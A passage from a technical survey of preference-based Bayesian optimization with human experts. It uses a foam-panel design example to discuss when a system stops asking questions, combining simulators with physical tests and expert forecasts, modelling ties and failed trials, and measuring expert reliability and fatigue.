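The calculation also depends on the probability the system assigns to each goal, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, panel X suits goal A, while panel Y is better by 0.5 under goal B. If the system assigns goal A a probability *p* of at least 50%, the expected gain in utility from a reliable answer is 0.5 × (1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.005 when *p* is 99%. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.01, the system stops asking once *p* exceeds 98%. If the engineer actually has goal B, the team then ends up with panel X and loses 0.5.

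If *p* is 100%, the expected value of asking is zero. Even if the engineer volunteered an answer, it would make no difference, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of her answer by the prior probability of goal B, which is zero, so the probability of goal B stays at zero.

A system can become confident in the wrong goal when its model doesn't include the true one. If it assumes a fixed exchange rate between stiffness and weight, more answers will usually make it more certain of some rate, even though the engineer's real rate changes at 30 N/mm. De Peuter and Kaski saw signs of this in their day-trip tests, where the true goals were not exactly among those the software could represent. Late in the search, all the methods had low uncertainty but large errors.

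Misreading the person's behaviour can have the same effect. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks remain. The person wants both at the side, but the robot thinks she probably wants one at the side and one on top. She places a block at the side, which is the only correct move for her goal but one of two correct moves for the other. If the robot assumes that she ignores its presence and chooses at random between correct moves, the probability it assigns to her true goal rises from *b* to

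2*b*/(1 + *b*).

If *b* was 25%, it rises to only 40%, so the robot puts the last block on top. Placing her block on top would have strengthened the robot's mistaken belief. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong goal, she can't correct it before it places the last block.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that she chooses her move to inform it. If she had wanted one block in each place, she could have made that clear by starting on top, so a block at the side signals that she wants both there. The robot can then correct itself, whatever it believed before. They prove that this approach is optimal and easy to compute when every goal has a distinct signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

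People have a reason to act as teachers. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

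A robot that interprets a person's actions as teaching can misread them. If the person with the blocks wants one in each place but puts the first at the side without considering what that signals to the robot, the robot will confidently build the wrong shape. A direct question reduces this risk because the engineer knows her answer is meant to inform the system.

The foam team can also keep the system from becoming too confident by reserving some probability for goals outside its model. If *p* is capped at 95% in the example with panels X and Y, a reliable answer always has an expected value of at least 0.025, so the system keeps asking as long as the penalty for a question is smaller than that. This only helps if the questions can reveal what the model is missing. Comparisons of stiffness and weight figures can't reveal that the expert cares about how the surface feels.

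## Combining simulation, physical tests and the expert's forecasts

So far, "experiment" has meant either a simulation or a test of a real panel, but the two differ in speed and accuracy. A simulation of a foam recipe might take ten minutes and be wrong by several N/mm, while a test of a real panel takes a week and measures the foam's actual stiffness. The engineer can also forecast which of two untested recipes will do better. Her forecast is evidence about outcomes, not about her preferences.

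| Source | Illustrative cost | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | $10 | Predicted stiffness and weight | Similar recipes have similar errors |
| Physical test | $1,000 | Measured figures and a panel to handle | The team can afford only a few |
| Expert's forecast | $1 | Which of two recipes will do better | Her beliefs about foam may be wrong |

### One model for the simulator and the laboratory

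If the simulator were always 3 N/mm too high, the team could subtract 3 from every result. In practice, the error usually varies from recipe to recipe. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, therefore give each source its own error function:

result from source *ℓ* = *f*(*x*) + *δ*_ℓ(*x*).

Here *f*(*x*) is the true value and *δ*_ℓ(*x*) is the source's error, which is zero for a physical test apart from measurement noise. The true value and each error have separate Gaussian processes. Results from different sources are related only through the true value, but results from the same simulator also share its errors, so even a thousand simulations can't outweigh a physical test.

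Suppose that stiffness varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 10 N/mm, that the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 4 N/mm, and that both have the kernel introduced earlier. The simulator predicts that two recipes, one unit apart, are both 10 N/mm above average. The joint model predicts 8.6 above average for each, give or take 3.7. The laboratory then makes the first recipe and measures it at 4 above average. The simulator was 6 too high there, so it was probably too high for the similar recipe as well. The prediction for the second recipe falls to 5.8, give or take 3.0, although the laboratory has not made it. For a recipe three units away with the same simulated stiffness, the prediction stays at 8.6.

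Poloczek and colleagues choose the next design and information source together, picking the pair with the highest value of information per unit of cost. If stiffness were all that mattered and the best panel so far were average, the value of information for an unknown recipe would be 4.0 N/mm from a physical test and 3.7 N/mm from a simulation. The simulation costs a hundredth as much, so it is the better choice. Repeating it would add nothing, because the simulator would make the same error. If the simulation predicts an average panel, a physical test of that recipe still has a value of 1.5 N/mm.

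The researchers tested the method on a stock-control problem, choosing eight settings to maximise a company's daily profit. The cheapest source cost 0.5 units per run, and its results differed from those of the most accurate source by an average of about 5% of the best possible profit. The other two sources cost 3.9 and 17.1 units per run. The method typically ran the cheapest source 60 to 80 times before first using the middle one. It used the middle source about ten times in the first 150 steps and the most expensive source at most once, near the end. A rival method that nearly always chose the most expensive source reached a similar profit at about 16 times the total cost. All three sources were simulators, and the one treated as the truth was a longer simulation.

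### When a cheap source makes the search worse

Learning that a source is useless also costs money. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, ran a standard multi-source method on a test function with six settings and a second source that cost a fifth as much as the real one. The second source sped up the search when it was a biased version of the target, but when it was an unrelated function, the method never caught up with a search that ignored it. In another test, the method spent 82% of its budget on an unrelated source that cost four-fifths as much as the real one.

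Their remedy is to run a cautious search alongside the ordinary one. In each round, the cautious search proposes a physical test, and the ordinary search proposes a run on any source. The system accepts the ordinary proposal only if the joint model can predict the cautious test's result with a small margin of error and the proposed run offers enough information for its price. Otherwise, the system runs the cautious test. When the system skips that test, the cautious search's own model uses the prediction in place of the result.

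Mikkola and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this puts an upper limit on the harm a bad source can do. The limit grows exponentially with the number of tests, so the guarantee is useful only in the first few rounds. In their experiments, the method generally protected the search from irrelevant sources. But when the source was excellent, one cautious version fell behind its ordinary counterpart later in the search.

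*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) recommends checking both the resources a simulator uses and how informative it is before relying on it. In all the study's experimental benchmarks, the approximate source used less than 17% of the resources the real one did, and the synthetic tests worked best at 5%. It can be hard to judge beforehand how informative a source is, so the study suggests using the first batch of results to see whether adding the approximate data improves predictions of the real results. The foam simulator easily passes the check on resources, so only its accuracy is left to check.

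### The expert's forecasts as data

Haltia and colleagues add the expert's forecasts to the same kind of model. Their method, Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization, assumes that the team already knows the utility function *U*. The probability that the expert expects *x* to do better than *x*′ is

Φ((*U*(*f*(*x*)) − *U*(*f*(*x*′))) / (√2 *σ*)),

where *σ* is the noise in her forecasts. This looks like the probit model of preference, but here the utility is given and the answer is evidence about *f*. Measurements are evidence about the same *f*, so one surrogate can learn from both.

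The researchers tested the method on four functions with two or six settings. Each run started with no data and had a budget of 150 units. Each measurement used 5 units and each comparison used 1. With a linear utility, the method finished with the best result, or one statistically tied for best, on every problem. A version that used only comparisons improved just as quickly at first and then levelled off. With a Chebyshev utility, a version that used only measurements overtook the full method by the end on one of two problems.

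It also beat CoExBO, an earlier method that uses comparisons to choose the next test but doesn't include them in the surrogate. Asking 50 or 100 questions at the start made CoExBO improve faster, but the budget ran out before this made up for the share the questions had used.

On the six-setting problem, the system started mostly with comparisons and then switched to measurements. It spent a larger share of its budget on comparisons when they cost less relative to measurements, but the extra comparisons did not make up for the missing measurements. When a measurement cost five times as much as a comparison, the budget covered about 45 comparisons and 21 measurements, and the final design had 98.6% of the best possible utility. When a measurement cost 20 times as much, the budget covered about 62 comparisons and only four measurements, and utility fell to 86% of the best possible.

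Noisier forecasts also reduced the share of the budget that went to comparisons. In the first quarter of the budget, that share fell only from 95% to 87% as *σ* rose from 0.1 to 0.5, but it dropped to 31% at *σ* = 1.0. Noisier measurements barely changed the split, although they lowered the final utility from 98.6% to 88%. The main results assume an exceptionally good forecaster, because an expert with *σ* = 0.1 would be right about 97% of random pairs if utility were normally distributed across designs. With *σ* = 1.0, the expert would be right about 75% of them.

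One limit that Haltia and colleagues name is that the expert's mental model may be biased, while the method treats every error as random noise. If the engineer wrongly believes that a certain filler always weakens foam, her forecasts for a dozen recipes that contain it will all be wrong in the same direction, and the system will count them as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Giving her forecasts their own error function, as Poloczek and colleagues do for simulators, might help. The system could then learn from physical tests that she underrates the filler.

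The second limit is that the method doesn't learn the utility in the same loop, and the utility is what the foam team is missing. The team can partly avoid the problem by asking about one property at a time. The engineer's answer to "Which recipe will be stiffer?" is a forecast that the system can use without knowing how much the engineer values stiffness.

### How good do the forecasts have to be?

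Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, simulated experts with systematic errors. They created each expert's beliefs by adding a random smooth function to the truth, so the expert was wrong in similar ways about similar designs. The system asked 100 comparison questions, then ran 50 tests. Two neural networks, one for the expert's beliefs and one for the truth, shared most of their layers, so the system could use what it had learned from the questions when it started learning from the tests. The weight on the expert's answers in training fell from 50% after the first test to about 7% after the last.

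With experts who were right 80% of the time, the search ranged from no faster than standard Bayesian optimization to 25 times as fast, depending on the function. Experts who were right only half the time made the search worse. With experts who were right at least 60% of the time, the final result was at least as good as without them, and most of the benefit came early in the search.

The researchers also tested eight students, who studied plots of three functions for two minutes each and then answered 25 questions about each one from memory. Their average accuracy was 70% to 76.5%, depending on the function, and individual scores ranged from 52% to 88%. Their answers sped up the search too. But the students were recalling a picture, which is different from an engineer's understanding of how foam cures. The wide range of scores is a good reason to check a few of the engineer's forecasts against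 panels that the laboratory has measured but she hasn't seen.

### Asking where the simulator is wrong

An engineer may be better at saying where a simulator goes wrong than at picking the best recipe. She might know, for example, that it ignores clumping, and that clumping is worst with a lot of filler and a fast cure. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, turn this kind of knowledge into data. An expert describes in writing what the cheap simulator leaves out. A language model then looks at pairs of designs and judges which one needs the more positive correction, or abstains if the description doesn't settle the matter. A Gaussian process turns these judgements into a function *b*(*x*), which gives the expected shape of the error. The full model is

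accurate result = *ρ* × cheap result + *κ* × *b*(*x*) + remaining error.

The accurate runs determine both *ρ* and *κ*. If the description is useless, *κ* should stay near zero, and if every judgement in it is backwards, *κ* becomes negative and corrects them. But changing the sign of *κ* can't fix a description that is right about filler and wrong about curing.

Han and colleagues tested the method on the design of a lithium-ion battery with seven settings. The faster of the two simulators left out how the electrolyte's concentration changes inside the cell. The language model was asked 24 questions. It abstained on 11 and answered the other 13 correctly. The method reduced the area under the regret curve by 61% compared with the same search without the expert's description. When the researchers varied the quality of the description and the choice of language model, the description accounted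 for about 93% of the variation in performance and the language model for about 2%. Both battery models were simulations, so the study doesn't show how well experts can describe the gap between a simulator and a real product.

### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods correct errors in properties that are already on the list. The engineer's tacit goal may also depend on properties that are not on the list, such as how a panel smells, how it feels or how easy it is to make. A utility function learned from simulated stiffness and weight has no term for any of these, so making the simulator more accurate doesn't help.

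The harm is greatest when the same setting improves a listed property and worsens an unlisted one. Suppose each percentage point of filler adds 1 unit of utility by making the panel stiffer, but the filler's smell lowers utility by 0.2 times the square of the percentage. The engineer's best recipe has 2.5% filler and is worth 1.25 units more than a recipe with none. A search based on simulated outcomes, which omit smell, would choose the most filler allowed. If that is 10%, stiffness adds 10 units and smell subtracts 20, so the recommended panel is worse than one with no filler. Measuring the panel's stiffness would not reveal the problem, because it would only confirm the simulation's prediction.

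Showing the expert more of the simulation's output can reveal some missing properties. In *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Coutinho, Castillo and Reis, 2024), an expert tuned a controller's two settings for a simulated industrial process. The expert compared pairs of graphs, chosen using EUBO, that showed how the process responded over time. Features of the curve could therefore influence the choice even if no summary figure captured them. At the end of each of five trials, the expert chose between the system's final result, the result of random sampling and the result of a search that mapped the Pareto front between two standard performance measures.

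After 30 simulated runs and 40 comparisons, the expert preferred the comparison-based result in three of the five trials. With half the budget, the expert preferred it in all five. Someone choosing at random among the three options would have a 21% chance of picking the comparison-based result in at least three trials, but only a 0.4% chance of picking it in all five. The second result is therefore much stronger evidence, although both came from one expert and one simulated process.

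That process had no measurement noise or outside disturbances. The expert had asked for "moderate controller action", and a controller that looks smooth in such a simulation might react to every small fluctuation in a real sensor's readings. Comparing the simulated graphs would never reveal this.

### Learning the utility from both kinds of test

There appears to be no published system from 2025 or 2026 that learns an unstated utility while using both a simulator and physical tests. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a method that learns an unstated utility from comparisons while running computationally intensive simulators, but its evaluations on such problems include no physical experiments.

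The closest design is probably that of Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*. They adjusted five settings that determine how a self-driving car accelerates, brakes and corners, with the aim of suiting a particular passenger. A simulator first scores each group of settings by how closely the car's speed matches that of a range of human drivers. The passenger's utility is then

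simulator's score + *δ*(*x*),

where the system learns the correction *δ* only from the passenger's comparisons. The system ran 100 simulations before asking anything. Standard preferential Bayesian optimization needed 10 to 15 comparisons to reach the regret that this method achieved before its first one. Each comparison takes two drives, so the simulations saved 20 to 30 drives. But the researchers ran only five trials, and they simulated both the passenger and the drives.

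The foam team could use the same structure. The starting score would be the utility learned from stiffness and weight, and the team would learn a correction that depends on the recipe from the engineer's choices between real panels. If she keeps rejecting panels with a lot of filler, the correction will lower their utility even if nobody has mentioned the smell. Nobody seems to have tested this use.

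*Virtual Laboratories* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2025) presents VAILabs, an open-source toolkit for connecting these parts. It has separate modules for models, decisions, simulated or physical experiments, and input from users. A researcher can replace a simulator with a laboratory instrument, or pause a run to inspect the results, without rebuilding the workflow. The researchers used it to re-implement three earlier projects. One searched for stable solar-cell materials through physical tests, one designed robots in simulation, and one designed drug molecules with feedback from a simulated chemist. None combined a simulator, physical tests and a real expert's preferences, and the paper doesn't measure whether the toolkit speeds up research.

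### A sensible order of work

The foam team could combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Simulate broadly.** Three hundred simulations cost as much as three panels. They show roughly which combinations of stiffness and weight are possible.
2. **Ask about simulated outcomes.** The engineer compares figures with the recipes hidden, and the system estimates her utility function.
3. **Ask where the simulator is likely to be wrong.** The engineer now sees the recipes on the shortlist and says which ones the simulator probably overrates. The system stores her answers as forecasts.
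4. **Make a few panels.** Most should be among the predicted best, but they should differ in filler and curing so that unlisted properties have a chance to show. One or two should test recipes where she and the simulator disagree.
5. **Ask again where the results were surprising.** The team updates the simulator's error function and asks new questions about outcomes unlike those she has already judged. The cycle then returns to simulation, with the corrected model.

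The right response in step 5 depends on the kind of surprise. In the earlier example, the first panel was 4.6 N/mm less stiff than predicted, with a margin of error of 3.7. The joint model can account for an ordinary miss like this. A miss of 10 would suggest that the simulator's errors are larger than the model assumes, so the team should make more panels before trusting the other predictions. The engineer's earlier answers would remain valid in either case because they were about the figures she saw.

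If a panel matches its predicted figures and the engineer still dislikes it, the team should ask her what is wrong with it, because more questions about stiffness and weight won't reveal the reason. If she says it smells, a technician can rate the smell of every later panel. The rating becomes a third property, which the system must learn from physical tests alone because the simulator can't predict it. If she can't say what is wrong, the team can still learn a correction from her choices between real panels.

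## When each comparison requires making a physical sample

When the expert has to taste, touch or watch the real thing, the team has to run an experiment before it can ask for a comparison. It then has to decide how many new samples to make for each comparison.

### Making samples and judging them

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo et al., 2025) separates the cost of producing a sample, *p*, from the cost of judging a pair, *e*. The team pays *p* only once per sample, however often the expert judges it. Standard preferential Bayesian optimization makes two new samples for each comparison, which costs 2*p* + *e*. Comparing one new sample with the previous one costs *p* + *e*, and comparing it with five old ones costs *p* + 5*e*.

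Suppose the budget is 100 units, *p* is 5, *e* is 1, and the team already has a few samples.

| Plan | Cost per round | New samples | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new samples | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| One new sample against the last | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| One new sample against five old ones | 10 | 10 | Up to 50 |

At these rates, the first plan is a poor trade because it gives up seven comparisons to gain two samples. Choosing between the other two is harder because the third gives up six samples to gain up to 34 comparisons. A middle course is to compare each new sample with two old ones, which takes 7 units per new sample and allows 14 new samples and 28 comparisons.

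Erarslan and colleagues tested the three plans in the table on seven simulated problems, with EUBO choosing the samples. They averaged the results over 30 runs, each with a budget of 30 units. When only judging used the budget, making two new samples gave the lowest regret on all seven problems. When only production used it, comparing each new sample with five old ones was best on all seven. When production and judging used equal amounts, comparing each new sample with the previous one was best on six of the seven, though sometimes by a small margin (0.023 against 0.028 on one problem).

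These tests don't show how expensive a sample has to be before five comparisons per sample are better than one. The foam team is well past that point, since each panel costs $1,000 and each answer costs $1. It should have the engineer compare each new panel with several earlier ones, for as long as she is willing.

### When samples spoil

Foam panels last for years, but many foods have to be judged fresh or warm. Storing old samples and restoring them to their original state adds a third cost. If that cost is too high, the expert can compare each new sample only with the one before it, so the comparisons form a chain.

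In a chain, each new sample is compared with the previous one. A terrible sample therefore makes two comparisons nearly uninformative, because it would lose to almost anything. Erarslan and colleagues' method for this case doesn't account for the second comparison, because it chooses each sample only for the information in the next answer.

The restriction may reduce final quality only slightly. Menn and colleagues tested the options in simulation, giving each the same number of experiments. On a scale where higher is better, their method averaged 0.87 when it compared each new trial with the best so far, 0.85 with two new trials per question, and 0.84 when it compared each trial with the last. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems. The share of failed trials differed more, at 11%, 12% and 17% respectively.

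A robot's movement can't be stored like a physical sample, but a recording or a graph can sometimes stand in for an earlier trial. This didn't work for one of Menn and colleagues' robots, a small self-balancing unicycle that the user steered by remote control. The user found it hard to remember how the best version had felt to drive, so they could drive it again when necessary. Because of these repeats, only 15 of the 20 trials in each task led to a decision.

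### A model with three answers

When two samples are bad in different ways, an expert may be unable to say which is better. Erarslan and colleagues let the expert answer "no difference" and build that answer into the model of choice. Let Δ be the utility of the new sample minus that of the previous one. The expert perceives Δ with a normal error, and reports a difference only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold *γ*, called the *just-noticeable difference*. If *λ* is again the standard deviation of the error in judging one sample, the probabilities are

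P(new is better) = Φ((Δ − *γ*)/(√2 *λ*)),

P(previous is better) = Φ((−Δ − *γ*)/(√2 *λ*)),

P(no difference) = 1 − P(new is better) − P(previous is better).

Setting *γ* to zero gives the ordinary probit model. With *λ* and *γ* both at 0.5, the probabilities are:

| True difference Δ | New is better | No difference | Previous is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
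| 1 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The likelihood of a session is the product of the probabilities of the expert's answers. The system combines this likelihood with a Gaussian process for the utility and estimates *γ* along with the length scales. It fixes *λ* and the overall scale of utility by convention. Results stayed similar when the researchers varied *λ* from a quarter of its usual value to four times it.

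### Choosing the next sample

The previous sample is fixed, so the system has to choose only the new one. It picks the design whose comparison should reveal the most about *g*\*, the highest utility that any design can reach. The score is

*α*(*x*) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | *g*\*)],

where H is the entropy of the three possible answers.

To estimate the second term, the system draws plausible values of *g*\* from its model. For each value, it discards the utility functions under which either sample would exceed that maximum, then recalculates the probabilities of the three answers. If knowing *g*\* would make the answer much easier to predict, the answer contains a lot of information about *g*\*. BALD uses the same kind of calculation to learn about the whole utility function. In Erarslan and colleagues' laboratory study, each choice took about five minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as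 the equipment needed to produce the next sample.

Ties can make the search more efficient. In the simulations, the method often finished with lower regret when the expert had a threshold than when every answer was decisive. Erarslan and colleagues explain that a comparison reveals little if the two samples are almost certain to tie, or if one is almost certain to win. The system therefore tends to choose designs predicted to differ from the last sample by about *γ*, which rules out much of the range.

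The threshold also gives the system a rough measure of how far apart two samples are in quality. If the expert picks one sample when "no difference" was an option, the gap was large enough to notice, which a forced choice would not show. For two equally good samples with *λ* and *γ* both at 0.5, the three-way answer contains about a quarter more Fisher information about the gap than a forced choice.

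### How many ties before the model matters?

In the main tests, random pairs tied between 10% and 34% of the time, depending on the problem. After 30 rounds, the three-answer method had the lowest average regret on all seven problems, and its lead over every rival was statistically significant on six. On Branin, a standard problem with two settings, its regret was 0.020, compared with 0.034 for EUBO and 0.031 for the same method without a threshold. It also ranked 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 69% for EUBO and 82% without the threshold.

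EUBO did best when there were no ties. Erarslan and colleagues report, based on two of the problems, that modelling ties became important at a tie rate of about 10%. But when they set the rate to 15% on every problem, EUBO still finished slightly ahead on two of the seven. At 30%, the three-answer method led on all seven.

The simulations probably overstate the advantage. The rival methods accept only two answers, so the researchers replaced each tie with a coin flip. A person who has to choose might do better than chance, because a difference too small to report can still influence a guess. Researchers who run listening tests also disagree about offering ties as an answer. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) notes that an international standard for paired comparisons leaves ties out, although including them tends to make results more precise.

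Erarslan and colleagues also argue that ties should affect which samples are chosen, as well as the fitted utility. To test this, they kept the three-answer model but chose samples by a simpler score, the predicted utility plus twice its margin of error. Regret on Branin rose from 0.020 to 0.047, or to 0.039 with a version that took the previous sample into account. Both versions also did worse on Branin than EUBO, even though EUBO received a random choice in place of each tie. The simpler score may therefore be a poor rule for this task, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of planning for ties.

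### Making plant-based meat

The researchers then tried the method on an extruder, a machine that turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous meat substitute. Three operators with different levels of experience adjusted its temperature, water feed rate and screw speed. After each change, they had to wait 5 to 10 minutes for the new material to come out, and judging it took about as long. Because they had to judge it warm, only the last sample was available for comparison. The method was designed for these two conditions.

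Each operator completed 30 rounds. The first 15 used settings fixed in advance, and the system chose the settings for the other 15 based on the operator's answers. The extruder then produced the system's final recommendation, and all three operators judged it good enough for the next stage of research. Each also made one to four attempts to find something better by any method they liked, but none preferred the result to the recommendation.

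This shows that the procedure works on real equipment and can lead to an acceptable product, but nobody tested whether it is better than an operator working alone. It may not be faster, since manual tuning for a new mixture can take a full working day and 30 rounds of 10 to 20 minutes would take 5 to 10 hours. No operator stopped after the first 15 rounds to test a recommendation, so we can't rule out that the fixed settings alone would have been enough.

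The attempts to beat the recommendation are weak evidence that it was the best possible. If one setting in ten were better, four random attempts would miss all of them 66% of the time. Experienced operators should do better than chance, but they were also judging the recommendation at the end of a long session. In the trajectories, the settings the system tried came close to its final recommendation in estimated utility, but the estimates came from the same model, and Erarslan and colleagues warn against reading this as convergence to the true optimum.

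The operators reported no difference only two to four times each (roughly 7% to 14% of their answers). That is around the level at which modelling ties began to help in the simulations, so the study provides little evidence about the value of allowing that answer. The chain may also have biased the answers, because the newer sample always came second. If operators tended to favour whatever they had just tasted or handled, the model could not correct for it.

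### Tuning a robot by watching it

Preferential methods are fairly new to robotics. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that they came mainly from outside the field, and that several hardware studies with human feedback used numerical ratings rather than comparisons. De Witte and colleagues at Ghent University tested comparisons on an industrial robot arm that pushed a square block towards a target about 42 cm away. The expert wanted the push to be quick, accurate and smooth. Four settings controlled how fast the robot corrected different kinds of error.

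The researchers first compared several ways of choosing pairs in simulation, then tested three of them on the real robot. Each run consisted of two random comparisons and 13 chosen by the algorithm, which took 30 pushes in total. They repeated every run with three random starting points. They also ran the same algorithms using the expert's cost formula to make the choices. The whole study took 630 pushes.

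EUBO gave the best results on the robot by that formula, but the formula was an imperfect measure because it did not match some of the expert's own choices. The ranking is also uncertain because each method had only three runs. The tests revealed practical problems, too. One rule kept proposing pushes close to the current best, and the algorithms sometimes got stuck at the edge of the allowed range for a setting.

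De Witte and colleagues then fitted a single utility function to all the expert's choices and searched it with ordinary Bayesian optimization, without asking the expert anything more. The resulting pushes scored better on the learned function than the ones the expert had guided, as expected, since the search was optimising that function. The expert's opinion of the pushes on the real robot also agreed with the function's predictions, which is the more useful result. A team that has to retune the same machine repeatedly might therefore need the expert only once, as long as the task stays similar.

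They also argue that researchers should count experiments instead of comparisons. Their 30 pushes produced 15 comparisons. Comparing each push with the one before would have produced 29, and recordings of all 30 would have allowed up to 435.

### Trials that fail

Some trials fail so badly that there is nothing worth comparing. Menn and colleagues' system ranks every failed trial below every successful one, so 12 successes and 3 failures add 36 artificial comparisons to the expert's own. The user decides what counts as a failure and can include a trial that worked but was very unpleasant. The system needs at least one success to start with. It can't guarantee safety, because it learns which settings are dangerous by trying some of them.

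The 63% reduction in failures reported earlier applies when the system compares each new trial with the best so far. In that case, the failure rate fell from 30% to 11%. When each question used two new trials, it fell only from 18% to 12%.

Menn and colleagues also tested the system on real robots. Three people each used 15 trials to tune a small quadcopter's backflip, and had two or three crashes. A crashed trial typically took 75 seconds, against 25 for a successful one. The three users ended up with different flips (one small, one round and one fast), so no single target would have suited all of them.

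In another test, the robot had to swing a pendulum upright. It failed in 4 of 20 trials with failure reports and in 8 of 20 with EUBO alone. With a small weight on the pendulum, it failed in 6 and 8 trials, respectively. The differences are in the expected direction, but with only one run of each method, they could easily be due to chance.

The pendulum test also showed that a failure can be bad luck, because the same starting settings failed in one run and worked in another. After 12 successes, one unlucky failure adds 12 artificial comparisons against settings that may be good. If a foam panel crumbles because of a bad batch of resin, the system will avoid similar recipes even though the recipe wasn't at fault. A surprising failure would be worth retesting before it is recorded, at least when the recipe is otherwise promising.

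### Searching near a good design

With dozens of settings, it can help to stay close to a promising design. The most reliable method in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (June 2026) searches a box around the current best design. The box doubles in size after several trials in a row beat the best so far, and halves after several in a row fail to. Another method uses comparisons with nearby designs to estimate which way utility rises and how that slope changes, then takes a step in the best direction.

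The researchers tested these methods on simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 settings. The box method found the best final designs on both, and the local methods generally produced fewer poor trials than searches of the whole range. That matters when each bad sample wastes materials or damages equipment. But every search started from the best of many random trials, and the purely local methods were less reliable without that starting point.

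Simulated trials take little effort to run, and these tests used many of them. The smaller robot needed 165 random trials and 330 guided ones, more than most experts could manage. The study included no human participants and left ties and failed trials for future work.

Ties are likely to be a particular problem for local search, because neighbouring designs are often hard to tell apart. For this reason, one of the methods sets a minimum distance between the designs it compares. A foam team with a trusted recipe could also search locally around it, but each change should be large enough for the engineer to notice. If she keeps answering "no difference", the next panel should differ more.

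## Errors, fatigue and changing preferences in the expert's answers

Most of the models so far assume the expert has a fixed utility function and makes independent random errors, but experts' answers go wrong in other ways too. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) gave two professional 3D artists a preference-based tool for simplifying 3D models and followed their everyday work for three months. In each round, the artist rated four versions of a model, and the system converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and adjusted nine settings.

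The loop often failed to reach a satisfactory result, and the artists' final ratings partly contradicted their earlier ones. After a laboratory study with 20 people, the researchers offered two explanations: the optimizer could not handle contradictory judgements, and the results it showed people influenced their next choices.

### Measuring reliability by asking again

The foam team can check the engineer's reliability by asking her some questions twice. If each answer is independently wrong with probability *e*, her two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

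P(agree) = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

With an error rate of 10%, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. Working backwards, an agreement rate *a* implies

*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1))/2.

Suppose the expert answers 50 questions a second time and gives the same answer to 41 of them (82%). The best estimate of her error rate is 10%, but anything from about 5% to 19% would fit this result. Fifty repeats would also use most of a budget of 75 answers. Ten repeats are more realistic. They can show that an expert is close to guessing, but they can't distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 15%.

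Repeating answers from memory makes the expert look too reliable. If she does this for half of the repeated questions, agreement rises to 91%, and the formula gives an error rate of just under 5% instead of 10%. She looks too unreliable if the team repeats only close pairs, on which she is wrong 30% of the time. Agreement then falls to 58%, and the formula gives an error rate of 30%, which is correct for close pairs but far too high for ordinary ones.

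The team can reduce both biases by waiting a day before repeating a comparison, swapping the positions of the two panels, and choosing repeats that range from easy to hard. It should then calculate agreement separately for easy and close pairs. Even a perfect score shows only that she is consistent, since she would also agree with herself if she misread the same column of figures every time.

### Slips and fatigue

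A slip is a wrong click or a misread figure, and it can happen on any pair, however easy. The telltale sign is an answer that contradicts a large predicted gap in utility. The probit model treats such an answer as almost impossible, so a single slip can count as overwhelming evidence against the engineer's true preferences. The remedy is to assume that a small share *ε* of her answers are pure chance:

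P(expert prefers *y*₁) = *ε*/2 + (1 − *ε*) × Φ((*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂))/(√2 *λ*)).

If *ε* is 4%, every answer has a probability of at least 2%, so one slip can shift the odds by a factor of at most 49. An undo button would also let her correct the slips she notices.

Very fast answers can be a warning sign. In their study of six answer interfaces, Ou and colleagues excluded 275 of 635 online participants, partly for spending less than three seconds on a round of text summaries or less than one second on a round of images. Such a cut-off suits anonymous paid workers better than experts. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025), 11 professional designers took 4.2 seconds on average to compare two advertisements, with a range of 1.0 to 23.1 seconds. If the foam engineer answers unusually quickly, the team should ask her again before discarding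 the answer.

Fatigue makes slips more common and encourages shortcuts, such as looking only at the weight or always picking the panel on the left. If the system places panels at random, the probability that she picks the left one at least 32 times out of 40 without favouring that side is about 1 in 11,000. A fall in agreement between repeated answers is harder to detect. If her error rate rose from 5% to 20%, agreement would fall from about 90% to 68%, but with only ten repeated questions at the start of the session and ten at the end, a drop from nine agreements to seven could easily be chance.

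Preventing fatigue is therefore easier than measuring it. The team can keep sessions short and ask the most important questions early. Burnat's QUIVER penalizes each adjustment more heavily as the expert tires, but the team could also model later answers as noisier.

The length of the session may matter more than the number of questions. The advertising designers made 50 comparisons per task in about three and a half minutes of decision time, and nine of the 11 rated their stress favourably. In a study of how designers work with an optimizer, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked people to test 40 designs in sessions that averaged 78 minutes, and most said they enjoyed the second half less. But stress and enjoyment are only indirect signs of accuracy.

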